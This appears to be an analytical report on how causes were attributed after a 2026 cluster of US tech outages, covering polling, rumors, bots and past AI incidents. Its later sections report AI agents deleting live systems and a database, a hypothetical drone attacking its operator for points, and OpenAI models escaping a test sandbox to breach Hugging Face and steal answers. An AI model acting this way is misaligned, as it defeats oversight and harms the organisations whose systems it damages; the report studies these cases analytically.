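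David Woods, a retired engineering professor at Ohio State University, gave Walker an explanation that fits more of the evidence than either side's. He said organisations were pushing complex systems to run faster and cheaper while cutting out cross-checks and stress tests. This would make failures more likely whether or not AI wrote any of the code. His explanation is also general enough to fit almost any outage, which makes it hard to test.

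### Was the cluster a coincidence?

Senator Josh Hawley told reporters that if the outages weren't connected, it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world". We can roughly check this against the usual rate of outages. Walker reported that Downdetector, a website where people report outages, typically records five major ones in 30 days. Microsoft, the FAA and Chase all failed within five days.

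If outages happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number in any period follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k outages is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!, where λ is the average number expected in the period. Five outages in 30 days means an average of 5/6, or about 0.83, in five days. The model gives a 43.5 percent chance of no outages in a given five-day window, 36.2 percent for one, 15.1 percent for two and about 5 percent for three or more. A year contains 73 such windows, so about four of them would have three or more major outages even if nothing connected them. People would also notice clusters that span two windows, so noticeable clusters should be somewhat more common than that.

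But these outages were unusually large, even for major ones. According to Lichtenberg, this was only the second time the FAA had grounded flights across the country since the attacks of September 2001. If we count only outages that large, the normal rate falls and the cluster becomes much more surprising. The first row below uses Downdetector's rate, and the others use invented rates.

| Normal rate of outages this large | Chance of three or more in five days | How often to expect it |
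|---|---|---|
| Five in 30 days | About 5% | About four times a year |
| One a month | About 0.07% | About once in 20 years |
| Four a year | About 0.003% | About once in 500 years |

How unusual the outages were depends almost entirely on what counts as a comparable outage, and people decided that after seeing what had failed. They also added to the list as the week went on. United's brief delay would hardly have made national news in October, but in November people took it as further evidence of a pattern. They would have been just as suspicious if a hospital network or a mobile phone company had failed instead of Chase, so the rate of comparable outages has to include every failure that would have alarmed them.

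The outages in the week ending 16 November were unusually large but not unusually frequent. Downdetector received nearly 6 million reports from the United States that week, its highest weekly total in a year, but it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than usual. Some of the extra reports may have come from people who had heard about the other outages and were quicker to report a slow website.

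The weakest assumption is that outages occur at a steady rate. Suppose a rush to install patches doubled the rate for a few months, to ten major outages in 30 days. The chance of three or more in five days would then rise from 5 percent to about 23 percent, even if no outage caused another and nobody attacked anything. Rubio and Warner's office could then both be right. The rush to patch can't explain the whole cluster, though. Of the three outages in the five-day window, only Chase's has a reported connection to AI-driven patches. Microsoft blamed a bug from July, and the FAA blamed a router that a technician was installing as part of an older modernisation programme.

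### The blackout rumor

While officials argued over what had already failed, a rumor spread that something much worse would happen on Tuesday 17 November. TikTok posts warned of a 90-day nationwide blackout. Whale News Daily, an X account that promotes cryptocurrency, predicted that the "global internet and banking system will be shut down" and that people would wake to empty bank accounts. It urged them to move their money into cryptocurrency stored on an offline device.

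*Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that fact-checkers at France 24 traced the rumor of a 90-day blackout to a routine test of the national emergency alert system, due at 2:20 p.m. that day. FEMA and the Federal Communications Commission had announced the test in September, two months before the outages, and federal rules require one at least every three years. The 90-day figure resembles one from FORTRESS America, a Pentagon program to let military bases run for that long without civilian power. Someone also altered footage of President Trump at a 9 November news conference to make him appear to announce the blackout, and the account that shared it was also promoting cryptocurrency.

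The alert test that started the rumor was real, as were its date and the military programme, and anyone could look them up. The outages then came just before the predicted date, which made the warning more believable. Short videos in French and Russian cited the Microsoft outage as a sign of what was coming. One Facebook video with more than 57,000 likes said the attack might be an electromagnetic pulse, a grid shutdown or "an AI takeover".

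FEMA replied on Facebook with a joke about enjoying fan theories, which may have reassured some people and irritated others. It also said that there was "no secret emergency" and that it had scheduled the test well in advance, which is the fact that best answers the rumor. On 17 November, about an hour before the test, PBS News published *Debunking social media posts that claim a 90-day blackout will start* (2026), a fact-check by PolitiFact. Unlike most rumors about causes, this one included a date, so everyone could see by Wednesday that it was false. Wilkins expected its believers to choose a later date.

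It's hard to know how many people believed it, because a like can mean agreement, amusement or a wish to see the next video. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, told Watford not to treat viral posts as evidence that public beliefs had changed. He said most such theories die "on the vine".

### Suspected bots

Sabin reported an analysis by PeakMetrics, a firm that monitors social media. The firm collected posts about six of the outages, judged which accounts were probably automated, and identified the posts that promoted conspiracy theories. Suspected bots wrote roughly 30 percent of the conspiracy posts. The share was 26 percent for Microsoft's outage, 31 percent for Bank of America's and 34 percent for Workday's. Suspected bots also wrote 28 percent of the posts that linked Chase's outage to other disruptions.

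Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often bots post about outages in general, and the article makes that comparison only for Workday. Suspected bots wrote 34 percent of the conspiracy posts about Workday and 27 percent of the other posts. Suppose that one in five posts about Workday promoted a conspiracy theory, about the same as the share of posts offering alternative explanations on the second day of Microsoft's outage. Out of 1,000 posts, suspected bots would then have written 284, including 68 conspiracy posts (24 percent), and people would have written 716, including 132 conspiracy posts (18 percent). Suspected bots were therefore somewhat more likely than people to promote conspiracy theories, but people still wrote about twice as many conspiracy posts.

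Some of the suspected bots may also have been people. The article gives no error rate for PeakMetrics' classification, and a person who reposts the same warning repeatedly can look automated. If conspiracy theorists do this more than other users, part of the gap between 34 and 27 percent would come from people misclassified as bots. PeakMetrics found clearer signs of automation during Microsoft's outage, when suspected bots posted identical messages linking the outage to the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to bank outages in Japan and Paraguay.

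Sabin describes the bots as exploiting public anxiety, and says that when nobody explains a failure, bots will fill the gap to "manufacture panic". The analysis doesn't show that, because it counted who posted, not who read the posts or whether anyone changed their mind. A spokesperson for PeakMetrics said that most of the bots were trying to exploit the platforms' algorithms, which could mean that their operators only wanted attention and would have posted about anything popular.

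Speculative posts about Microsoft's outage nearly tripled on the second day, after the disruption had lasted more than 12 hours. This is consistent with rumor growing while the facts stay unclear, although more people had also lost their email by then. By Monday, people were using each new failure to explain the previous one. More than half of the posts about Chase's outage linked it to other recent failures. Some people also shared a fake statement attributed to Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, which fuelled speculation that North Korean and Russian hackers were behind the bank outages.

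### Stockpiling and cash

Some people acted on their fears. Kansas Press Association's *Why conspiracy theories thrive during uncertainty* (2026) cites a Washington Post report of 19 November that Americans were buying emergency supplies. Ma reported more shoppers stocking up at Costco and Walmart. David Bellinger, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, wrote that anxiety about the Microsoft outage, the ground stop and "apocalyptic concerns" on social media had contributed to higher sales of emergency goods at Costco. He gave several causes, and the quoted part of his note contains no sales figure, so it can't show how much of the buying came from the blackout rumor.

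People already had other reasons to worry. Hackers had hit hundreds of companies and institutions in what people called "Black October", the stock market had fallen sharply, and CNN had reported on 16 November that Iran might be planning an attack in Washington with a radioactive "dirty bomb". The British government had started a campaign in October advising people to keep three days of supplies. The White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, left on 19 November. Kansas Press Association says he stepped down, with no reported connection to the outages, while Ma says the White House removed him.

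Miller (2026), in *Shoppers were panic-buying after ground stop, tech outages, analysts say*, described the purchases as panic, but a household didn't have to believe in a 90-day blackout to buy extra water. It only had to think, correctly, that another bank or airline might fail, and it would eventually use the water anyway. Officials' advice was also less clear than it sounded. Mullin said that Americans had no need to stockpile, while Vice President JD Vance said that they needn't rush to buy food and water, "but you have to be prepared for everything".

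The two worried FEMA officials told the Washington Post that they had trouble believing the outages were a coincidence. One said, "There is nothing on this scale that has happened before in this many sectors". Neither was reported to have evidence of an attack, and their job doesn't involve investigating bank software. But former classmates were asking the one who hadn't withdrawn cash whether they should prepare for an emergency. A classmate who heard that someone at FEMA was worried would probably have taken it more seriously than Rubio's assurance on television, and would have had no way of knowing that the official was guessing too.

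## What surveys show about suspicion and trust

Polls are needed to estimate how many Americans suspected a cyberattack in November 2026, because viral posts and worried shoppers don't show how common the suspicion was. Pollsters began asking on 18 November, six days after Microsoft's email failed. By then officials had denied a cyberattack several times, and ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) reported the same day that they were still trying to calm people's fears. The polls therefore measured the suspicion that remained after the denials, including among people who had never heard them.

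### Who suspected an attack

The polling company Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,050 likely voters on 18, 19 and 22 November. *Tech Troubles*, its report on the survey, found that 46 percent thought the outages were part of a coordinated cyberattack on American infrastructure, 28 percent thought they were just a coincidence, and 26 percent were not sure. The margin of error was 3 percentage points.

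Suspicion was about equally common in both parties. *Are Tech Outages Just Glitches, Or Part Of A Plan?*, an article on the advocacy site Conservative HQ, reports that 48 percent of Democrats, 46 percent of Republicans and 43 percent of unaffiliated voters suspected an attack. If each group had about 350 people, the margin of error for each figure would be about 5 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The gap between women (50 percent) and men (42 percent) is more likely to be real.

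The parties differed more over whether Congress should pay to upgrade air traffic control. Seventy-six percent of Republicans said it should, compared with 62 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of unaffiliated voters. The Trump administration had asked for that money, whereas politicians in both parties, including Hawley and Jeffries, had raised suspicions about the outages.

Conservative HQ also wrote that almost half of "Americans" rejected the official explanation for outages such as the air traffic failure. But Rasmussen had polled only likely voters, and its question about an attack was about online outages.

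The Economist/YouGov (2026) polled 1,623 US citizens from 20 to 23 November. Two-thirds thought major tech outages had been happening more often than usual. Sixty-five percent were worried about major cyberattacks on American computer systems, including 27 percent who were very worried (YouGov, *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often*, 2026).

Downdetector's count suggests that the two-thirds may have mistaken unusually large outages for unusually frequent ones. Respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as "major".

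The order of the questions may have led more respondents to say they were worried. In the published list, the question about worry comes after one on whether a cyberattack had caused the air traffic outages and two on tech outages in general. If respondents answered in that order, the pollster had just reminded them of reasons to worry.

### Explanations missing from the questions

Rasmussen's respondents could choose a coincidence, a coordinated attack or "not sure". Senator Warner's office had blamed rushed patches, which would be a shared cause without an attacker. None of the three answers fits that explanation, so a respondent who believed it could reasonably have chosen any of them.

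The Economist/YouGov asked separately whether a cyberattack had caused the air traffic outages and whether the tech outages were related. The table shows how people with different beliefs might have answered each poll.

| What the respondent believes | Rasmussen's choices | Did a cyberattack cause the air traffic outages? | Were the tech outages related? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state attacked several systems at once | Coordinated attack | Yes | Yes |
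| Different criminals attacked the FAA and the banks | Neither fits | Yes | No |
| Several organisations rushed out patches for flaws that AI had found | Neither fits | No | Yes |
| An AI system was damaging networks by itself | Probably coordinated attack | Unclear | Yes |
| Each organisation had its own unrelated fault | Coincidence | No | No |

Rasmussen asked only one question, so its poll can't separate people who suspect rushed patches from people who see a coincidence, as two questions can. Because the answer choices did not mention AI, the poll also can't show how many voters agreed with Mullin that AI was to blame. Anyone who feared a rogue AI would probably have chosen the cyberattack, so Rasmussen would have counted people who blamed AI too readily as people who suspected hackers.

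The answer choices also don't measure how sure people were. Conservative HQ describes the 46 percent as finding an attack "more likely" than a coincidence. A voter who sees a 40 percent chance of an attack, a 30 percent chance of a coincidence and a 30 percent chance of a shared cause without an attacker would choose the attack while thinking there probably wasn't one. YouGov's *Which comes closer to your view about the technology outages* (2026), a one-question poll on 19 November, has the same limitation because it recorded which way people leaned but not how strongly. Neither poll can show whether people were well calibrated, and a voter who only leaned towards an attack has hardly misattributed the cause.

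Asking about only one suspect can also affect a poll's result. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. A poll published by the trade group NetChoice asked how responsible Microsoft was, and 67 percent said very or somewhat responsible. That answer has some basis, since Microsoft made the operating system that crashed, but it doesn't show whether people blamed Microsoft more than CrowdStrike. After an AI incident, a pollster who asked only about the AI developer could similarly report that most people held the developer responsible.

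Some people will agree with almost any statement a pollster reads. Seth Hill and Margaret Roberts (2023) found that this habit can inflate estimates of conspiracy beliefs in the United States and China by up to 50 percent. Scott Clifford, Yongkwang Kim and Brian Sullivan (2019) recommended offering a conventional explanation beside the conspiracy theory, with an option for people who have no opinion. Rasmussen did roughly that, so its 46 percent is probably lower than the share who would have agreed that "the outages were a coordinated attack". But the alternative it offered, "just a coincidence", was a weak version of the official explanation because it left out maintenance and technical changes.

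### Belief and distrust

PBS News' *Why do people believe recent tech failures must be connected?* (2026) attributed the suspicion to how brains and social media platforms work. But people sometimes tell pollsters things they don't believe. Researchers call this expressive responding when people do it to show support for one side or hostility to another.

Just after Donald Trump's first inauguration, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans a photograph of the crowd there and one of the crowd at Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked which had more people. Trump's crowd was visibly smaller, but 15 percent of Trump voters chose it, compared with 2 percent of Clinton voters. Few of the 15 percent can have misjudged the pictures that badly, so most were probably defending Trump.

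Some people give survey answers that favor their party even when they don't believe them, and paying for correct answers can reduce this. John Bullock and colleagues (2015) found that small payments cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions about politics by more than half. But Adam Berinsky (2018) found that most people who said they believed rumors, such as the claim that Obama was a Muslim, seemed to mean it.

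The November question resembles Berinsky's rumors more than Schaffner and Luks's photographs, because respondents couldn't see the cause of an outage for themselves. Party loyalty also can't explain much of the result, because Democrats didn't choose the cyberattack much more often than Republicans did, which they should have done if they were expressing hostility to the Trump administration.

People could still have been expressing a distrust that both parties share, such as distrust of large companies. In 2016, Chapman University asked Americans whether the government was concealing what it knew about "the North Dakota crash", and about a third agreed. The researchers had invented the crash, so these respondents can't have had an earlier belief about it and probably answered from their general opinion of the government.

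The same could have happened with the outages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 percent of voters really thought an attack was more likely, and that 23 percent of the others chose that answer to show that they distrusted the people in charge. The poll would still have found 46 percent. The two groups would need different things from officials, because evidence that a router failed might persuade the first group, but the second never believed there was an attack.

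Paying respondents for correct answers would not separate the two groups early in an AI incident, because nobody would yet know which answers were correct. A pollster could promise to pay once investigators reported, but people who distrust investigators may not want their payment to depend on the findings. It is simpler to ask respondents how likely they think an explanation is, as a percentage, instead of asking them to choose one, and this would at least show who was unsure.

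### How much trust officials and companies would start with

In a September 2026 survey by the Associated Press, the research centre NORC and USAFacts, about six in ten American adults said they trusted federal information on foreign affairs, elections, immigration, abortion or the environment "only a little" or "not at all" (Fortune, *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them*, 2026). The share with little or no trust in federal information about education had risen from 37 percent in 2019 to 53 percent.

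Much of this distrust depends on who is president. Republicans' distrust rose under Joe Biden and fell when Trump returned, while Democrats' moved in the opposite direction. In the September survey, 60 percent of Democrats had low trust in federal information about crime, compared with 32 percent of Republicans. The exception was vaccines, where about six in ten people in each party had low trust.

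Trust in officials therefore doesn't explain the November suspicion very well. Republicans were far more inclined than Democrats to believe federal information, but almost as likely to suspect an attack that federal officials had denied. Perhaps many voters had not heard the denials, or trusted the government on crime but not on cybersecurity. The September survey can't settle this, because none of its reported topics was close to cybersecurity.

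Officials can also lose trust through acts unrelated to an incident. Jeremy Cove, a Republican from Missouri who voted for Trump, said he trusted the administration on vaccines but not on climate change. He added that "renaming Lake Ontario to Lake America" had made him distrust it more.

Confidence in the agencies that would respond depends on the task. In November 2025, 54 percent of Americans told the Reagan Foundation (2025) that they had a great deal of trust in the military's ability to keep the country safe, but 29 percent had a great deal of trust in its ability to prevent a cyberattack from another country, and another 35 percent had some. In March 2026, after a crash at LaGuardia Airport in New York, 77 percent still rated the safety record of American air travel good or excellent, according to YouGov's *Republicans get more blame than Democrats for partial government shutdown*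 (2026). However, people can trust a service such as air travel without trusting what the government says about it, and most have flown themselves.

AI companies would start with little trust as well. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59 percent of American adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. More recently, a July 2026 YouGov survey of around 1,200 adults found that 71 percent thought tech companies had too much power and 2 percent too little, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026). The Little Tech Association commissioned that survey, and its founding members, which include Replit, have an interest in curbing their larger rivals. Thinking a company is too powerful is also different from thinking it lies about outages, though the two opinions probably go together.

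Americans are not unusually distrustful of government. In 2023, 27 percent of British adults told the Office for National Statistics that they trusted the national government, and the average across the 30 countries in that year's OECD survey was 39 percent. The British question was about the government as a whole and the American one was about its information, so the figures don't show which country trusts its government more. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the United States 44 percent did, compared with 89 percent in India. The same statement about an AI incident could therefore have quite different effects in the two countries.

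### Timing, panels and conduct

Nobody polled the public during the first hours of the ground stop, when people had the least information. Rasmussen began polling five days later, after the FAA had published its early findings. A poll that late can't show which explanation people thought of first or how many had since changed their minds. Rasmussen also combined interviews from 18, 19 and 22 November into one result, which hides any change over those days.

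These polls also can't show how the denials or the outages affected opinion, because pollsters did not interview the same people before and after. Without Rubio's denial, the 46 percent might have been 60 percent, or it might have been 40 percent if the denial made some people more suspicious. The September survey gives only a rough starting point for trust, because different people answered it and an election took place between it and the outages.

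A panel survey, in which researchers interview the same people more than once, can show who changed their minds. Brookings' *How Americans' confidence in technology firms has dropped* describes one that YouGov conducted in the summer of 2018 and again between July and October 2021. Confidence fell more for tech companies than for any other type of institution. The fall can't have come from interviewing a more suspicious group the second time, because the respondents were the same. But the interviews were about three years apart, and the panel alone can't separate the effect of the pandemic from the effects of what tech companies did in that time. To study an AI incident this way, researchers would need to recruit a panel in advance and contact it again within hours, which would be difficult if the incident had cut off phones or the internet.

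Stated belief is also a poor guide to what people will do. The 46 percent represents tens of millions of voters, and if most of them had acted as though the country were under attack, the reports from November would have described much more than busy aisles at Costco. Some may not have believed it strongly, and others may have seen nothing useful to do. People may also withdraw cash without believing in an attack. Officials planning for an AI incident would learn more about the likely demand for cash by asking people what they did during the last outage than by asking who they thought had caused it.

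## How past failures of AI systems were explained

The November polls asked about outages in which AI's role is still unclear. In several other failures, investigators or developers eventually worked out what an AI system had done, so we can compare the first public explanation with a later, better one. Some early accounts blamed AI for things that never happened, while others blamed a person and overlooked the AI system. One of these failures killed a woman in Arizona, but most did far less harm than a serious AI incident would.

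### The fatal Uber crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had hired Rafaela Vasquez to sit in the driver's seat and take over in an emergency. The next day Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said that Uber was probably not at fault (Jenkins, 2018, *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault*). She had watched video from the car's outward-facing cameras, in which Herzberg seemed to come out of deep shadow. In a second interview Moir called the crash "unavoidable", and news outlets around the world repeated the claim.

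Three months later, Moir's own investigators found the crash "entirely avoidable", according to the Phoenix New Times article *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash*. Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show, and the police wanted prosecutors to charge her with manslaughter. Moir regretted that her remarks had become a distraction but did not say she should have kept quiet.

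The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents. The agency's staff went to the road at night and found that the streetlights lit it well enough for a driver to see someone crossing. Moir had based her conclusion on genuine footage, but the camera had made the road look darker than it was.

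The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then a bicycle, then something else, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict where she was going. It also could not account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and then not to brake hard if hard braking could no longer prevent the crash.

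Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet, but the tablet's records showed that she hadn't. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react. Any of several changes might have saved Herzberg.

| Change | Likely effect | Who could have made it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator watches the road | She stops in time or hits Herzberg more slowly | Vasquez, or Uber by checking its videos of operators |
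| Volvo's built-in emergency braking stays on | The car stops or slows, judging by tests on the same model | Uber, which had switched it off to avoid radar interference |
| The car runs the software Uber had six months later | The car starts braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Uber's simulation | Uber |
| Herzberg uses the crosswalk about 300 feet away | No collision | Herzberg |

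The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The agency doesn't assign blame, but "probable cause" sounds like a verdict. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on the company, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019). Green objected in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause even after explaining why 72 uneventful trips along the same route would wear down an operator's attention.

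Only Vasquez was held criminally liable. Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* that a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber in March 2019, although the company had settled with Herzberg's family. Newsday (2023) reported that Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment more than five years after the crash and received three years of supervised probation.

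### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame despite having had limited control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. At Three Mile Island, newspapers focused on the operators' errors, although the control room gave the operators no direct reading of a crucial water level. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had little practice flying without it. The crash killed 228 people, and American headlines about it focused on the pilots.

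Elish doesn't expect the operator to be blamed after every failure. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had found fault with the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned. An operator is more likely to be blamed soon after a well-publicised failure, if the operator seemed to be in charge and the machine did what its designers intended.

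The Uber crash only partly fits this. Moir at first blamed Herzberg but did not rule out charges against Vasquez, and news coverage shifted to Vasquez after footage showed her looking down. Vasquez also had more control than a pilot facing a dozen contradictory alarms, because she could have put away her phone, which Uber forbade operators to use.

But her lapse was also predictable. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are bad at monitoring a system that almost always works. Uber had still cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely looked at the videos of operators. If Uber had replaced Vasquez the week before the crash and changed nothing else, the risk would have been much the same.

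"Limited control" is a matter of degree, so almost any operator could be made to fit the idea of a crumple zone. Testing the idea properly would take experiments that vary how much control people have and measure how much they are blamed, which a study of famous accidents can't do.

### Amazon's coding agent

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI tools had been involved in at least two outages at its cloud division in December 2025. In one, engineers let an agent called Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Standard. The interruption lasted 13 hours. GeekWire reported that the Financial Times story led the technology news site Techmeme for seven hours before Amazon issued a rebuttal.

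Amazon said the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions. The company called the report of a second outage "entirely false". It had also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", saying the same thing could happen with any tool or by hand. Gizmodo replied that although a person could have made this error, an AI agent made it.

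The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest. Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, but says someone had set the permissions wrongly. The outage required both the bad permissions and the decision to delete, so how much AI mattered depends on how likely an engineer with the same permissions would have been to do the same thing. Suppose engineers delete a live system once in 10,000 such tasks, and the agent once in 500. Using the agent then made the outage 20 times as likely, and calling its involvement a "coincidence" is misleading. If the two rates are equal, Amazon has a point. Neither Amazon nor its critics gave either rate.

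In response, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This would help prevent careless mistakes by both engineers and AI agents, so it doesn't settle the question either.

Blaming "user error" protected the product, as Elish would predict. But the user was an unnamed Amazon engineer, and no published account shows that anyone was punished, so this is at most a mild case of a moral crumple zone. Amazon took responsibility for its permissions while clearing a tool that it sells. The Financial Times' sources may have had their own motives, since Gizmodo reported that Amazon had steered its engineers towards Kiro when many would have preferred other companies' tools.

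The argument resumed in March, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) described an internal Amazon document that had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Someone deleted the phrase before the meeting Amazon had prepared the document for. The deletion could have been a cover-up or the removal of a hasty guess, and only Amazon's incident reviews would show which.

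Amazon replied publicly that none of the outages involved AI-written code, and that the Financial Times had already corrected part of its first report. Only one outage had involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause of that outage "unrelated to AI". Most people would probably say that AI had something to do with it, because the tool repeated the wiki's error and the engineer trusted the tool. A company can in good faith deny that "AI caused the outage" if it means only that AI didn't write the code, while the public hears a much broader denial.

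People with no product to protect sometimes blame themselves too. Nolan's article describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent when it erased the live database behind his website. A setup mistake on his new laptop had led the agent to treat the live system as safe to delete. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it make changes without checking them himself. The Replit customer blamed the agent, but that agent had been told not to act without approval, whereas Grigorev had chosen to let his proceed.

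### Machines credited with too much

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led the US Air Force's AI testing, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator when ordered not to fire. After its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. The story spread around the world in early June. The Air Force said that it had never run such a simulation, and Hamilton said that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment.

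People had fairly good reasons to believe the story. It came from the official in charge, included a precise and surprising detail about the tower, and illustrated the real problem that a system trained to maximise a score may do so in ways its designers never wanted. Hamilton still thought the outcome plausible after withdrawing the story. But a plausible example is not evidence that something happened, and a summary of a talk can easily present a hypothetical example as a real event.

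Something similar happened on a larger scale in early 2026 with Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch. Screenshots spread of agents founding a religion and discussing how to talk without humans listening. The security company Wiz then found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site had no way to check whether an AI system had written a post. A person could write one directly or tell an agent what to write. This doesn't prove that a person was behind any given screenshot, but without knowing who wrote the posts, nobody could treat them as evidence of what agents do when left alone.

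Even a real agent may be acting on its owner's instructions. That February, an agent built with OpenClaw submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, then published a post attacking the volunteer who rejected it. PRNEWS's *The New Crisis Window* describes the agent as "literally 'offended'" and says that news agencies and social media users spread the story as an example of AI revenge. The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the post, but had given the agent written instructions to hold strong opinions and not back down. If that is true, the agent chose its own target, but its owner had told it to be combative, which explains the post without the grudge that "revenge" implies.

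### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise told reporters that a human driver had caused the first collision and that its taxi had braked hard. Both statements were true, but they left out that the taxi had then dragged the pedestrian. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said the company had shown it only the footage up to the first stop. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video.

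The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to show regulators the whole video but had internet problems. Staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud because they expected regulators to see it in the video. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Later that year, Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation.

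Cruise's first account correctly said that a human driver had started the accident, and it contained no false statements, but it left out the dragging, which Cruise's own system had caused. The company could have blamed the driver for the collision and also disclosed the dragging. It would still have faced questions about its software, but probably not about its honesty. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis a year later, though high costs and strong competitors also contributed to that decision.

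### Asking Grok about Grok

The AI company xAI had to explain the behaviour of its chatbot, Grok, three times in 2025. In February, users discovered that Grok had instructions to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, of spreading misinformation. A senior engineer blamed a new employee who had come from OpenAI. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. In July, Grok praised Hitler. The company blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that made Grok echo users' extremist posts, and said the underlying model was not at fault.

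Each of xAI's three explanations was specific and may well be true. After the May episode, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions, so outsiders could check some of the company's claims, but not who had made the changes. xAI blamed an individual in the first two explanations, and in the third it said the model it sells was not at fault. The first unauthorised change might have been bad luck, but after the second, three months later, the better question was why one employee could alter a public chatbot without anyone else's approval.

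Reporters and users also asked Grok for explanations. In May, it told some of them that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim of white genocide in South Africa, and news stories quoted this answer. The answer was roughly consistent with what xAI said later, perhaps because a chatbot's instructions are part of the text it processes and it can sometimes repeat them. When X briefly suspended Grok's account in August, Grok gave several conflicting reasons, including its comments on Gaza. Musk said that the suspension was an error and that Grok didn't know why it had happened.

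Grok's answer about its instructions deserves more weight than its answers about the suspension. People at X had made the decision to suspend it, and Grok had no access to that decision, so its answers about it were guesses. The wording of a question also shapes the reply. Around the start of 2026, one user asked Grok to write an apology for sexualised images it had generated, and several outlets reported that Grok had apologised. Another user asked for a defiant refusal to apologise and got one. Neither reply showed what xAI had found or planned to fix.

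### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most serious well-documented AI incident of 2026 became public on 16 July, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had breached some of its systems. Hugging Face did not know which model the agent had used. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had breached the systems during a test, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

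OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack with their usual safeguards turned off. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an unreleased model that OpenAI called "even more capable". According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the models broke out of the closed test environment and then into Hugging Face to steal the answers instead of solving the test.

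Hugging Face's first account holds up well. The company described what it had seen and admitted that it was missing a central fact. Many readers would still have pictured a criminal using an AI tool, since that was the familiar explanation and Hugging Face could see little that would have ruled it out. OpenAI had the evidence that no person had chosen the target. If OpenAI had missed the connection or kept quiet about it, investigators might still be looking for a human attacker.

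Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. People could still blame OpenAI for not preventing the intrusion, since it had switched off the safeguards and built the environment that failed to contain its models. Neither "Rogue AI hacks a company" nor "OpenAI attacked a company by accident" fully explains the incident, because the first omits those decisions and the second omits that the models chose whom to attack.

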